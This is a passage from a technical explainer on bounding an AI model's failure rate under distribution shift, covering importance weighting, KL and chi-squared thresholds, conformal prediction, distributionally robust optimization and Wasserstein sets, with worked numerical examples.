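Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the case where the class of models contains one that is always wrong and the variance of the weights is at least B²/n. There is then a fixed positive probability that the weighted estimate misses the true risk of some model in the class by at least √[(M − 1)/(4n)]. A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on M, which is inherent to weighting.

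The effective sample size, n/M, is a common summary of how much weighting increases the number of cases needed. If the weights are unrelated to the losses, a weighted average varies about as much as an unweighted average of n/M cases drawn directly from Q. The assistant's 10,000 tests have an effective size of about 9,500. Testers can estimate the effective size from a sample by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. If one of 1,000 test prompts has a weight of 1,000 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective size is about 4.

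### Weights without a cap

For many ordinary pairs of distributions, the density ratio has no finite cap. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a commentary on the paper by Cortes and colleagues, gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and slightly different means, 0 and 0.05. Their density ratio increases without limit as x increases, so B is infinite. But with a variance of 1, the ratio doesn't reach 2 until x is nearly 14 standard deviations above the mean, and M is only 1.0025, so weighting requires practically no extra samples.

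For such situations, Cortes and colleagues prove a second bound that requires only that M be finite. Its sampling error shrinks more slowly, as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes more than six times as many cases instead of four.

M can also be infinite. For normal distributions, this happens when the source's standard deviation is at most about 0.71 times the target's. In an experiment, Cortes and colleagues trained linear classifiers on weighted examples from mixtures of two-dimensional normal distributions. When the ratio of source to target standard deviation was 0.75, the classifiers learned the task quickly. When it was 0.3, their average error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. A source that is too narrow yields only a few points far from its centre, and their enormous weights determine which classifier training selects.

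Practitioners often respond by capping the weights, for example replacing every weight above 20 with 20. This reduces the variance but makes the estimated risk too low, by up to the target probability that the cap removes. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, capping fewer than 1% of the weights changed nothing, and capping more made the classifiers worse. Grouping weights of similar size and using each group's average worked better than using the original weights.

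### The cost in many dimensions

Small differences in many features multiply. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with independent features of variance 1, and the mean of each feature differs by s. For one feature, the density ratio is exp(sx − s²/2), and the average of its square under P is exp(s²). For d independent features, the second moment is the product of d such factors:

M = exp(d × s²)

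With 40 features and a shift of 0.5 in each, M is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A million source cases are then worth about 45 target cases. With 20 features, they would be worth about 6,700. The total variation distance is only 0.2 for any one feature, but it is 0.89 for all 40 together.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) studies the required sample size in terms of the chi-squared divergence, which is M − 1, and examines how dimension affects it. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from several divergences and finds that KL and chi-squared give sharper conditions than total variation. Total variation can't exceed 1, so it barely distinguishes a shift that requires thousands of samples from one that requires billions.

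A cap on the ratio becomes a very restrictive assumption in many dimensions. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2021) examines studies that compare treated and untreated people. Analysts usually assume that everyone's chance of treatment, given their recorded features, stays a fixed distance from 0 and 1. The paper shows that, unless the features are strongly correlated, this assumption forces the average difference between the two groups' feature means towards zero as the number of features grows.

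The shift in a feature's mean from P to Q equals the covariance between that feature and the weights. If the features are uncorrelated under P and have variance 1, the squared shifts sum to at most the variance of the weights, M − 1, which is at most B − 1. With B = 10 and 900 features, the typical shift per feature is therefore at most 0.1 standard deviations. Recording more about each prompt makes covariate shift more plausible, because fewer causes of failure remain hidden, but it also makes a small B less plausible.

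*Ghost in the Kernel* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) replaces the cap on the density ratio with a weaker condition, a finite Rényi divergence, which admits distributions over unbounded features. The paper analyses in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. It studies a simplified network called a linear transformer and obtains learning rates that don't depend on the dimension. The risk is averaged over tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the result covers a new task of a familiar kind but not a change in the kinds of task that users bring.

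### The KL threshold

M can overstate the cost, because extremely rare cases with huge weights may dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in many large systems the number of samples that is both necessary and sufficient is roughly:

n ≈ exp(KL(Q‖P))

The average of the log weight over the target distribution Q is the KL divergence of Q from the source. If the log weight stays close to this average, a typical target case has a weight of about exp(KL), so it is about exp(KL) times rarer in the source than in the target. A tester therefore needs about exp(KL) source draws to see the kind of cases that matter in use.

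Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the two measures on sequences of N coin tosses. If the source coin is fair, the target coin lands heads 75% of the time, and N is 100, the KL divergence is 13.1. This gives a threshold of about 480,000 sequences, whereas M is about 4.9 billion. The threshold is approximate because the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 4.8, which corresponds to a factor of more than 100 in either direction. For the normal distributions in 40 dimensions, exp(KL) is only 148, but the logarithm of the weight still has a standard deviation of 3.2. Many target cases have weights in the thousands, so 148 samples would not be enough for a reliable estimate.

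*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two measures differ because squaring the weights amplifies outliers, while taking logarithms dampens them. Exp(KL) is never larger than M, and it can be finite when M is infinite. But the threshold is only the point where estimates begin to work. The error bound in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem shrinks at best as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes at least 16 times as many samples.

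Below the threshold, the estimate is usually too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this with a loss of 1 on every case, so the true average is 1. With far too few samples, the weighted average probably comes out well below 1, because the cases with large weights are missing. A tester would conclude that the model is safer than it is. The effective sample size computed from the same data is not a reliable check, since it also depends on the missing weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis object similarly to judging accuracy by the sample variance.

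### Weights cannot replace missing failures

For rare failures, an estimate needs to be accurate relative to the failure rate. An error of 0.1 percentage points is small if the rate is 10%, but ten times the rate itself if the rate is 0.01%. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the relevant KL divergence is then between the distribution of failing cases in use and the source distribution. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) sharpen this into an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. Applied to failures, the condition requires n × R(Q) to become far larger than the weights of nearly all failing cases in use.

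Beh and colleagues also point out the simpler requirement that n × R(P), the expected number of failures among the tests, must grow without limit. If the tests contain no failures, the weighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are. Suppose every failure has a weight of 10, so that a failure rate of one in 10,000 under P becomes one in 1,000 under Q. A set of 10,000 source tests has a 37% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the tester would estimate a rate of zero and would need the capped-ratio bound to report a valid upper limit of 0.3%.

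Reweighting works worst when failures are much rarer in testing than in use. If the model fails on 1% of cases in use but on only one in a million in testing, 10,000 cases from use would contain about 100 failures, while 10,000 test cases would almost certainly contain none. For the same reason, reweighting works better when the test distribution deliberately includes many difficult cases. Engineers use importance sampling in this way to estimate the probability that a structure or machine will fail. They sample from a distribution in which failures are common, then give those failures less weight.

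### Long sequences

Conversations and multi-step tasks are sequences, and the density ratio of a sequence is the product of the ratios at its steps, each conditional on the earlier steps. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) uses such products to estimate, from data gathered under one policy (a rule for choosing actions), how well another would perform. The variance of these weights is again M − 1, with M computed for whole sequences.

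The KL divergence of a sequence is the sum of the average divergences at its steps. Suppose each step contributes 0.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), which is about the divergence produced by a shift from a 50/50 choice to a 72/28 one. Over 200 steps the total is 20 nats, and the threshold is e²⁰, or about 485 million complete sequences. If every step is such a two-way choice, M exceeds 10¹⁵. Halving the divergence per step reduces the threshold to about 22,000 sequences, and doubling the number of steps squares the threshold.

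Only steps whose conditional probabilities change contribute to the total divergence. If the same model produces the answers in testing and in use, its choices have a probability ratio of 1 given the same preceding text, so the divergence comes from users, tools and other parts of the environment. If the shift affects only the opening request, and everything afterwards follows the same conditional probabilities, the divergence doesn't grow with length. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with length when the environment keeps behaving differently throughout the task.

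### Estimating the weights

The theorems assume that the tester knows w(x), but testers seldom do. If only the shares of a few known categories have changed, as in the assistant's breakdown, the tester can estimate w(x) by counting how often each category occurs.

For richer inputs, testers usually train a domain classifier, as they do to estimate the H-divergence. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, the density ratio is the classifier's probability for "target" divided by its probability for "source". An input with a target probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 4. The method is least reliable where the weights are largest, because changing the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the weight from 99 to 999, and there are few source examples in that region to correct an error. Testers can also skip the classifier and choose weights that make the average features of the source sample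 match those of the target sample. According to *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, estimating w is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard in high dimensions.

An error in the weights changes the question that the tests answer. Suppose the estimated weights average 1 over the source. They are then the exact weights for some other target distribution, Q′, and the weighted tests estimate R(Q′). By the total variation bound, the guarantee for the real target needs an extra term:

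R(Q) ≤ R(Q′) + TV(Q, Q′)

If the two distributions are 0.01 apart, the guaranteed bound on the failure rate can't go below 1%, however rarely the model fails. Bounding the ratio of each true weight to its estimate avoids this floor. If no true weight is more than 1.5 times its estimate, R(Q) is at most 1.5 × R(Q′). But this bound must hold for every input, including those too rare to appear in the samples, so the tester has to justify it with knowledge about how the shift arose.

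### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration cases to decide how many answers a model should offer. Instead of a single diagnosis, for example, the model gives a set of possible diagnoses that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developers define a score that is high when an answer fits an input badly, and compute it for the correct answer in each calibration case. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, they use the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

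The guarantee depends only on symmetry. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. This is true even of a poor model, although its sets will be large.

Covariate shift breaks the symmetry between the calibration cases and the new case. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting each case, including the new one, in proportion to its density ratio. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases scoring at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. In an experiment on predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time after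 an artificial shift, and weighting brought the average back to about 90%.

Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which can make the prediction sets larger. Suppose the 99 calibration cases each have a weight of 1 and the new input has a weight of 20. The calibration cases then have only 83% of the total weight, which is less than the required 90%, so the set has to include every possible answer, which is valid but uninformative. The 90% probability is also an average over target cases, so the sets may contain the right answer far less often for a particular group of users.

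The method requires the same covariate shift and overlap assumptions as any other weighting method. If the developers estimate the weights from separate data, the guarantee holds exactly for Q′, the distribution those weights imply. For the real target Q, the probability may be lower by as much as the total variation distance TV(Q, Q′). If that distance is 0.05, a nominal 90% guarantee drops to 85%.

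## Guarantees over f-divergence sets

Importance weighting and the divergence bounds both need a known target distribution, or at least a sample from it. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) needs neither. Testers choose a radius, ρ, and the guarantee must hold for every distribution Q within that distance of P. These distributions form the uncertainty set, and the limit on the failure rate is the model's highest risk over this set.

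The distance here is an f-divergence, which is the average under P of a convex function f of the density ratio w. For KL divergence, f(w) = w ln(w), and for chi-squared, f(w) = (w − 1)². The densities are over input-label pairs, so the set can include changes in the labels as well as in the inputs.

The definition of the chi-squared divergence varies between papers. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as above, while Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it as half that, so a radius of 0.1 in their paper is a radius of 0.2 here.

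### The worst case over a KL set

The worst case looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but for KL divergence it reduces to a search over one positive number, t. Let A be the average of exp(tℓ) under P, where ℓ is the model's loss on a case. Multiplying the probability of each case by exp(tℓ)/A gives a new distribution, T, in which cases with high losses are more common. Substituting T into the definition of KL divergence gives:

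KL(Q‖T) = KL(Q‖P) − t × R(Q) + ln(A)

The left side is never negative and KL(Q‖P) is at most ρ, so for every t:

R(Q) ≤ [ρ + ln(A)]/t

Any t gives a valid limit, and the smallest of these limits is the exact worst case. If some T lies exactly ρ from P, T belongs to the set and its risk equals the limit. Duchi and Namkoong use a formula that covers every f-divergence and requires a search over two numbers.

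Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of test prompts and the radius is 0.1 nats. Then A = 1 + 0.01 × (exp(t) − 1). Setting t = 1 gives a limit of 11.7%, and the best value, t ≈ 2.16, gives about 8%. In this worst case, every failing prompt becomes about eight times as common. Converting the same radius to total variation with Pinsker's inequality would give a limit of 23%. The KL formula gives a tighter limit because it accounts for how rarely the assistant fails.

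### The worst case over a chi-squared set

For chi-squared, write the density ratio as 1 + u. The average of u under P is 0, and the average of u² is at most ρ. The change in risk, R(Q) − R(P), is the average of u × (ℓ − R(P)). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the two averages of squares. With V for the variance of the loss under P:

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + √(ρV)

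The limit is the mean loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation. For the assistant, the variance V is 0.01 × 0.99, and a radius of 0.1 gives a limit of about 4.1%.

The formula is exact only while the ratio that attains it, 1 + √(ρ/V) × (ℓ − R(P)), is never negative. This requires ρ to be at most V divided by the square of the gap between the mean loss and the lowest loss. For right-or-wrong answers, the condition holds until the limit reaches 100%, which for the assistant happens at a radius of 99. With graded losses, it can fail at a much smaller radius. If the loss is 0 on 10% of cases, 0.5 on 80% and 1 on 10%, the formula is exact only up to a radius of 0.2. At a radius of 0.8, it gives a limit of 0.70, which is still valid but higher than the true worst case of 0.68.

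*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that other smooth f-divergences produce worst-case weights of the same form when the radius is small. For KL, the approximate limit is R(P) + √(2ρV). At a radius of 0.001 nats, this gives 1.44% for the assistant, close to the exact 1.48%. At 0.1 nats, it gives 5.4% when the exact limit is 8%, so the approximation understates the risk.

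### Capping the ratio and conditional value at risk

Another set caps the density ratio at 1/α, where α is between 0 and 1. The worst distribution in this set gives the largest permitted weight to the cases with the highest losses, so it consists entirely of the worst fraction α of cases, and its risk is their average loss. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For right-or-wrong answers, it is the smaller of R(P)/α and 100%, which is the capped-ratio bound with B = 1/α.

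Under the cap, no case is more than 1/α times as likely under Q as under P, so P is a mixture in which Q has a share of at least α. The set therefore contains every subpopulation that makes up at least α of the source. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, uses the average over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety measure for comparing models. Apart from sampling error, this average bounds the mean score under any new mixture in which no prompt becomes more than 20 times as common.

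The three kinds of set react differently to improvements in the model:

| Source failure rate | KL radius 0.1 | Chi-squared radius 0.1 | Ratio capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7% | 19.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.33% | 0.1% |

Cutting the assistant's failure rate from 1% to 0.01% lowers the capped-ratio limit by a factor of 100, the chi-squared limit by a factor of 13 and the KL limit by a factor of less than 4. At a failure rate of one in a million, the KL limit is still about 1.2%. KL divergence grows slowly with the density ratio, so very rare failures can be thousands of times more common under Q even when the radius is small.

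### What a finite sample can establish

Testers have a sample from P, not P itself, so they compute the worst case over reweightings of their test cases. Duchi and Namkoong bound the error of this calculation for a family of divergences in which f grows like the k-th power of the density ratio, with k above 1. Chi-squared is the case k = 2. For one fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, write c = √(1 + ρ). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the computed and true worst cases over a chi-squared set differ by at most:

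(10/√n) × c² × max(c/(c − 1), 2) × [½ + √(ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(n))]

For a radius of 0.1, 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, this error bound is about 12, although no loss exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 1.2 billion tests. The theorem shows how fast the error shrinks, but its constants are far too large for a certificate.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks with the number of tests n as n^(−1/2) when k is 2 or more, and as n^(−(k−1)/k) when k is between 1 and 2. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many tests for k = 2, eight times as many for k = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many for k = 1.1. Duchi and Namkoong also prove lower bounds with the same exponents, so no estimator can avoid this slowdown across all distributions.

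The slowdown comes from rare cases. At a fixed radius, a lower k permits larger density ratios, so the set contains distributions that concentrate on cases the sample has probably missed. If the assistant fails on one prompt in 10,000, a set of 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of containing no failures. The computed worst-case failure rate is then 0 for either divergence, while the true rate at a radius of 0.1 is 0.33% for chi-squared and 2.3% for KL. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same difficulty in systems that learn by trial and error. With KL sets, the estimation error can shrink arbitrarily slowly unless the probability of the rarest possible outcome has a lower limit.

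For a fixed model with right-or-wrong answers, testers can avoid the theorem's large constants. The worst case over either set rises with R(P), so they can use an upper confidence limit on R(P) in the formula. For example, 100 failures in 10,000 prompts give a confidence limit of 1.2%. The resulting limit on R(Q) is 8.7% for a KL radius of 0.1 and 4.6% for a chi-squared radius of 0.1.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

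CVaR is very pessimistic if a subpopulation can be any collection of cases. The worst 1% of the assistant's prompts are then all prompts it fails on, so the failure rate is 100%. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) let testers choose attributes, Z, such as age, region or prompt length, and consider only subpopulations defined by Z. They average the expected loss given Z over the worst fraction α of the population. If Z is the kind of prompt, the worst 1% are medical prompts, on which the assistant fails 20% of the time.

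Li and colleagues cannot observe the expected loss given Z, so they train a second model on part of the test data to predict the first model's loss from Z. On the rest of the data, they average the highest predicted losses and correct that average using the actual losses of the same cases. They then swap the parts, repeat the procedure and average the results. The method does not require a list of vulnerable groups beforehand, which matters when poor performance depends on a combination of attributes such as age and race. But the estimate can be too low if the second model misses the pattern in the losses. Their finite-sample bound includes a term for this misspecification and divides the estimation error by α, so small subpopulations need much more data.

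They applied the method to 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between people. A linear model predicted doses about as well as three more complex models, both on average and on the worst 5% of patients. All four did badly on that 5%, with losses up to six times the average.

A second experiment compared four neural networks that classify land use in satellite images. On images taken up to 2013, all had an accuracy of about 60%, and a network trained with invariant risk minimization had the lowest average loss. A network based on CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, did best on the worst-subpopulation estimates. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP network was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. On images from Africa, the CLIP network was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. The later images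 are not a subpopulation of the earlier ones, so the guarantee didn't formally cover them. The experiment is evidence that the worst-subpopulation estimates can rank models, but not that their numerical limits hold in later years.

### How small a shift would break the model

Testers can also fix the worst acceptable performance and ask how small a shift would reach it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a model's stability as the smallest KL(Q‖P) for which its risk under Q is at least a threshold y. Rearranging the KL formula gives:

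stability = the largest value of t × y − ln(A), over all t

If the assistant's failure rate is 1% and the threshold is 5%, its stability is 0.041 nats. The shift in the hypothetical breakdown was 0.022 nats, so no shift of that size could raise the failure rate to 5%.

Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on the US National Health Interview Survey. They trained three classifiers on 2015 data, each using 396 features, to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. They considered shifts in only ten core variables, such as employment, health status and the number of home visits by health professionals, and assumed that everything else kept the same distribution given those ten. The threshold was an error rate of 44%, about three times the ordinary rate.

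| Classifier | Test error in 2015 | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

LightGBM had the lowest test error and the lowest stability. Its accuracy fell substantially on data from the following years, while that of logistic regression and the random forest held steady. LightGBM relied heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed greatly. The stability measure was less successful at comparing logistic regression with the random forest. Their scores differed, but they did about equally well in later years. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that the measure may still be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

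High thresholds are also harder to assess because they depend on rarer losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, for unbounded losses with roughly exponential tails, the estimation error shrinks as n^(−1/2) for moderate thresholds and more slowly for high ones, whatever the method.

### Choosing the radius

Some DRO guarantees use a radius that covers only sampling error. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which treats 2n times the KL divergence between the sample and P as a standard chi-squared variable. For three kinds of prompt and 10,000 tests, the 95% radius is about 0.0003 nats. The shift in the assistant's breakdown is more than 70 times larger. This radius protects against an unlucky sample and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so a guarantee against a change in use needs a radius that stays fixed.

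Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of that radius an important open question. They suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on groups made from the training data, or on a small dataset from a population known to be difficult. In their simulations, this improved performance on minority groups while only slightly reducing average performance. They acknowledge that the formal guarantee still covers only the shifts inside the chosen set. Li and colleagues object more generally that researchers have chosen such sets for mathematical convenience, and that the resulting shifts are hard to interpret.

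Testers could use measurements of past shifts to set the radius. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), DRO has an advantage over a rival method when the size of a shift is known but its direction is not, because testers can set the radius to that size. The size of a shift in prompts is hard to know, though, because comparing the shares of a few categories gives only a lower bound on the KL divergence.

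Li and colleagues answer the objection about interpretation by having testers choose a minimum subpopulation size, α. In the warfarin study they set α to 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The result then covers every subpopulation of at least that size, including ones nobody has named. Testers can also start from the highest acceptable loss and report the smallest α at which the model meets it. If the highest acceptable loss is 5% and any collection of prompts counts as a subpopulation, the smallest α for the assistant is 20%.

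Namkoong and colleagues argue that engineers can judge an acceptable loss more easily than a distance between distributions. They compare this with the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which became credible partly because only an implausibly strong hidden factor could otherwise have explained the data. Their reasoning supports comparing models by stability, but a guarantee also requires an argument that the real shift will be smaller than 0.041 nats. *The s-value* (2021), which measures the smallest KL shift that would reverse the sign of a statistical estimate, likewise advises basing thresholds on the shift expected between settings.

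Knowledge about the shift can narrow the set. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) separates shifts into an observable part and a part due to unrecorded variables. Its worst-case bounds use the strength of the unrecorded variables in place of a radius. Testers can learn about that strength from the data only if they have labels from the target distribution.

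### Cases that never occur under P

KL and chi-squared sets contain only distributions whose cases are all possible under P. The general definition of f-divergence in *Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact 𝒫 against 𝒫ᶜ* (2026) includes a penalty for the share of Q that falls on cases impossible under P. The penalty equals that share times the limit of f(w)/w as w grows. For KL and chi-squared this limit is infinite, so even one such case in a billion puts Q outside the set, however large the radius. For total variation the limit is ½, so those sets can include distributions with new cases.

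The restriction covers new answers as well as new inputs. If "Who is the prime minister?" had only one correct answer during testing, a distribution in which the correct answer is different lies outside the set. Distributions in which very rare cases under P become common are nearly as hard to include. If one test prompt in a billion is in Swahili and 5% of prompts in use are, the KL divergence is at least 0.84 nats.

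Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on handwritten digits, replacing up to 10% of the images with typed digits, then tested the classifiers on typed digits. With 10% typed digits in the training data, robust training reduced the error from 2.1% to 0.61%. Without any, it reduced the error only from 17.35% to 16.78%. Robust training can give more weight to typed digits only if the training data contain some.

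Namkoong and colleagues reply that the restriction matters little in practice, because their measure applies to the distribution of losses, not inputs. A new input may produce a loss that was already possible. Suppose none of the test prompts were in Swahili, but 5% of prompts in use are, and the assistant fails on all of those. Its failure rate rises from 1% in testing to 5.95% in use. The KL divergence between the two distributions of prompts is infinite, but between the distributions of losses it is only 0.058 nats, so a radius of 0.1 on the losses covers the change.

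The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes the radius much harder to justify. Comparing unlabelled prompts no longer gives any information about the distance, because the distance now depends only on failures. When answers are either right or wrong, assuming that the loss distribution moves by at most 0.1 nats is the same as assuming that a 1% failure rate won't rise above 8%, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

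Other researchers enlarge the set. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) measures stability against both corrupted data and changes in frequency, with parameters that weight the two. Duchi and Namkoong point to Wasserstein sets, which can include new inputs, but note that practical formulas for the worst case over these sets exist only under restrictive conditions.

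## Guarantees over Wasserstein sets

Wasserstein sets measure a shift by how far cases have moved, so they can include distributions with inputs that never occur under P. KL and chi-squared sets exclude such distributions. To use Wasserstein sets, testers must choose a cost function, which defines how different any two inputs are. This choice is difficult for text and actions.

### The cost of moving probability

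*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes the Wasserstein distance as the least cost of turning one pile of dirt into another. Let c(z, z′) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from case z to case z′, with c(z, z) = 0. A transport plan specifies how much probability to move between each pair of cases, and W(P, Q) is the lowest total cost of any plan that turns P into Q.

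For example, suppose prompts contain 0, 1 or 5 typing errors, and the distance between two prompts is the difference in their number of errors.

| | 0 errors | 1 error | 5 errors | Total variation from P | Wasserstein distance from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source P | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Target A | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Target B | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A and B each differ from P in 10% of the probability, so both are the same total variation distance from P. Turning P into A moves that 10% by one error, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, while turning P into B moves it by five, which gives 0.5. If every move counted as a distance of 1, however far it went, the Wasserstein distance would equal the total variation distance.

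Moving probability to a case that is impossible under P adds only a finite amount to the Wasserstein distance. If 5% of prompts change from English to Swahili, and the cost function places each Swahili prompt at distance 1 from its English version, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.05, although the KL divergence is infinite. The date stamp that made total variation equal to 1 adds little to the Wasserstein distance if the cost function places each stamped prompt very close to its unstamped version.

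Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out a related defect of KL sets. When inputs vary continuously, a KL set centred on a finite sample never contains the distribution that produced the sample. A Wasserstein set does contain that distribution if the radius is large enough.

### What the worst case does to each data point

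As with KL sets, finding the worst case reduces to a search over one number. Let γ be a price per unit of transport cost, and define the adjusted loss of a case as the most that a move could achieve after paying that price:

φ(z) = max over z′ of [ℓ(z′) − γ × c(z, z′)]

Take any plan that turns P into Q at a total cost of at most ρ. By the definition of φ, the loss at the end of each move is at most φ(z) + γ × c(z, z′). Averaging over the plan gives, for every γ:

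R(Q) ≤ γρ + average over P of φ(z)

Blanchet and Murthy (2016) prove in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* that the smallest of these limits equals the worst case. Their theorem covers very general spaces, including the paths of random processes, and mainly requires that the loss take the higher value wherever it jumps. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove a version for sets centred on a sample and show that a standard convex optimization program can compute the worst case when the loss is a maximum of concave functions.

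The maximization inside φ treats each data point separately. Suppose the model has a loss of 0.1 on one case, 0.4 on another at distance 0.2 from it, and 0.9 on a third at distance 1 from it. The table gives each loss minus the penalty for moving there from the first case.

| Price γ | Stay | Move by 0.2 | Move by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0.1** | 0 | −1.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | **0.2** | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.4** |

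When the penalty for moving is high, the case stays where it is. As the penalty falls, the case moves first to the nearby case and then to the distant one. A small radius corresponds to a high penalty. If every case under P looked like this one and the radius were 0.05, a quarter of them would move by 0.2 in the worst distribution, and the risk would rise from 0.1 to 0.175.

Blanchet and Murthy show that the worst distribution uses the entire budget ρ unless the optimal Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint is zero. A multiplier of zero means the budget is large enough to move all the probability to the inputs with the highest loss.

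### Losses that change gradually

A loss has Lipschitz constant L if it never changes by more than L times the distance between two cases. Under any transport plan, R(Q) − R(P) is the average of ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z), which is at most L times the average distance moved. With distance as the transport cost, the cheapest plan gives:

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + L × W(P, Q) ≤ R(P) + Lρ

With a constant of 2 and a radius of 0.05, the risk rises by at most 0.10, so an assistant with an average loss of 0.01 in testing would average at most 0.11 in use. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, by a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, no smaller multiple of the distance would work for every function with the same constant.

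For the shift from English to Swahili, the total variation bound is tighter, because only 5% of prompts change and the risk can rise by at most 0.05. The Lipschitz bound is tighter when many cases move a little. If every prompt moves by 0.05, the total variation distance may be 1, which makes that bound vacuous, but the Lipschitz bound is still 0.11.

The constant must hold wherever the shift could move cases, including regions with no test data. Testing the assistant on English prompts gives no evidence that its loss changes gradually as prompts shift from English to Swahili. Developers have to establish that from the structure of the model or assume it.

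### When failure is a yes-or-no event

A failure rate is the average of a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, and on continuous inputs such a loss has no Lipschitz constant. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, every source case is at 0 and the loss is 1 at every positive number. Moving every case by a tiny distance makes them all fail, so the worst-case failure rate is 100% for every positive radius, even though the source failure rate is zero.

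Blanchet and Murthy show that the worst distribution moves the test cases nearest to a failure first. The worst-case failure rate equals the share of P within a certain distance of a failure, and the radius determines that distance. If many cases are at exactly that distance, only some of them move.

Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of test prompts. Another 2% are at distance 0.5 from a prompt on which it fails, 10% are at distance 1, and the rest are at distance 5 or more. If the radius is 0.05, moving the nearest 2% uses 0.01 of it. The remaining 0.04 is enough to move another 4% of prompts by a distance of 1, so the worst-case failure rate is 1% + 2% + 4% = 7%.

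If the developers reduced the test failure rate to 0.01% without changing the other distances, the limit would still be 6.01%. To lower it much further, they would have to move the remaining failures away from ordinary prompts. A simpler bound makes the same point. Any case that starts at distance r or more from a failure costs at least r to turn into one, so a budget of ρ can convert at most ρ/r of the probability:

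R(Q) ≤ share of P closer than r to a failure + ρ/r

With a radius of 0.05, keeping the second term below 0.1% requires a distance of more than 50.

Testers seldom know these distances. Finding a failure close to a test prompt proves that the distance is small, but finding none doesn't prove that it is large. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst nearby input is NP-hard for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component whose output has a sharp corner. No known method solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case.

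### A radius computed from the data

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the radius to cover sampling error. They centre the set on N samples and make it just large enough to contain P with probability 1 − δ. When the data have more than two dimensions and extreme values are rare enough, the radius is:

ρ = [ln(C/δ)/(C′N)]^(1/m)

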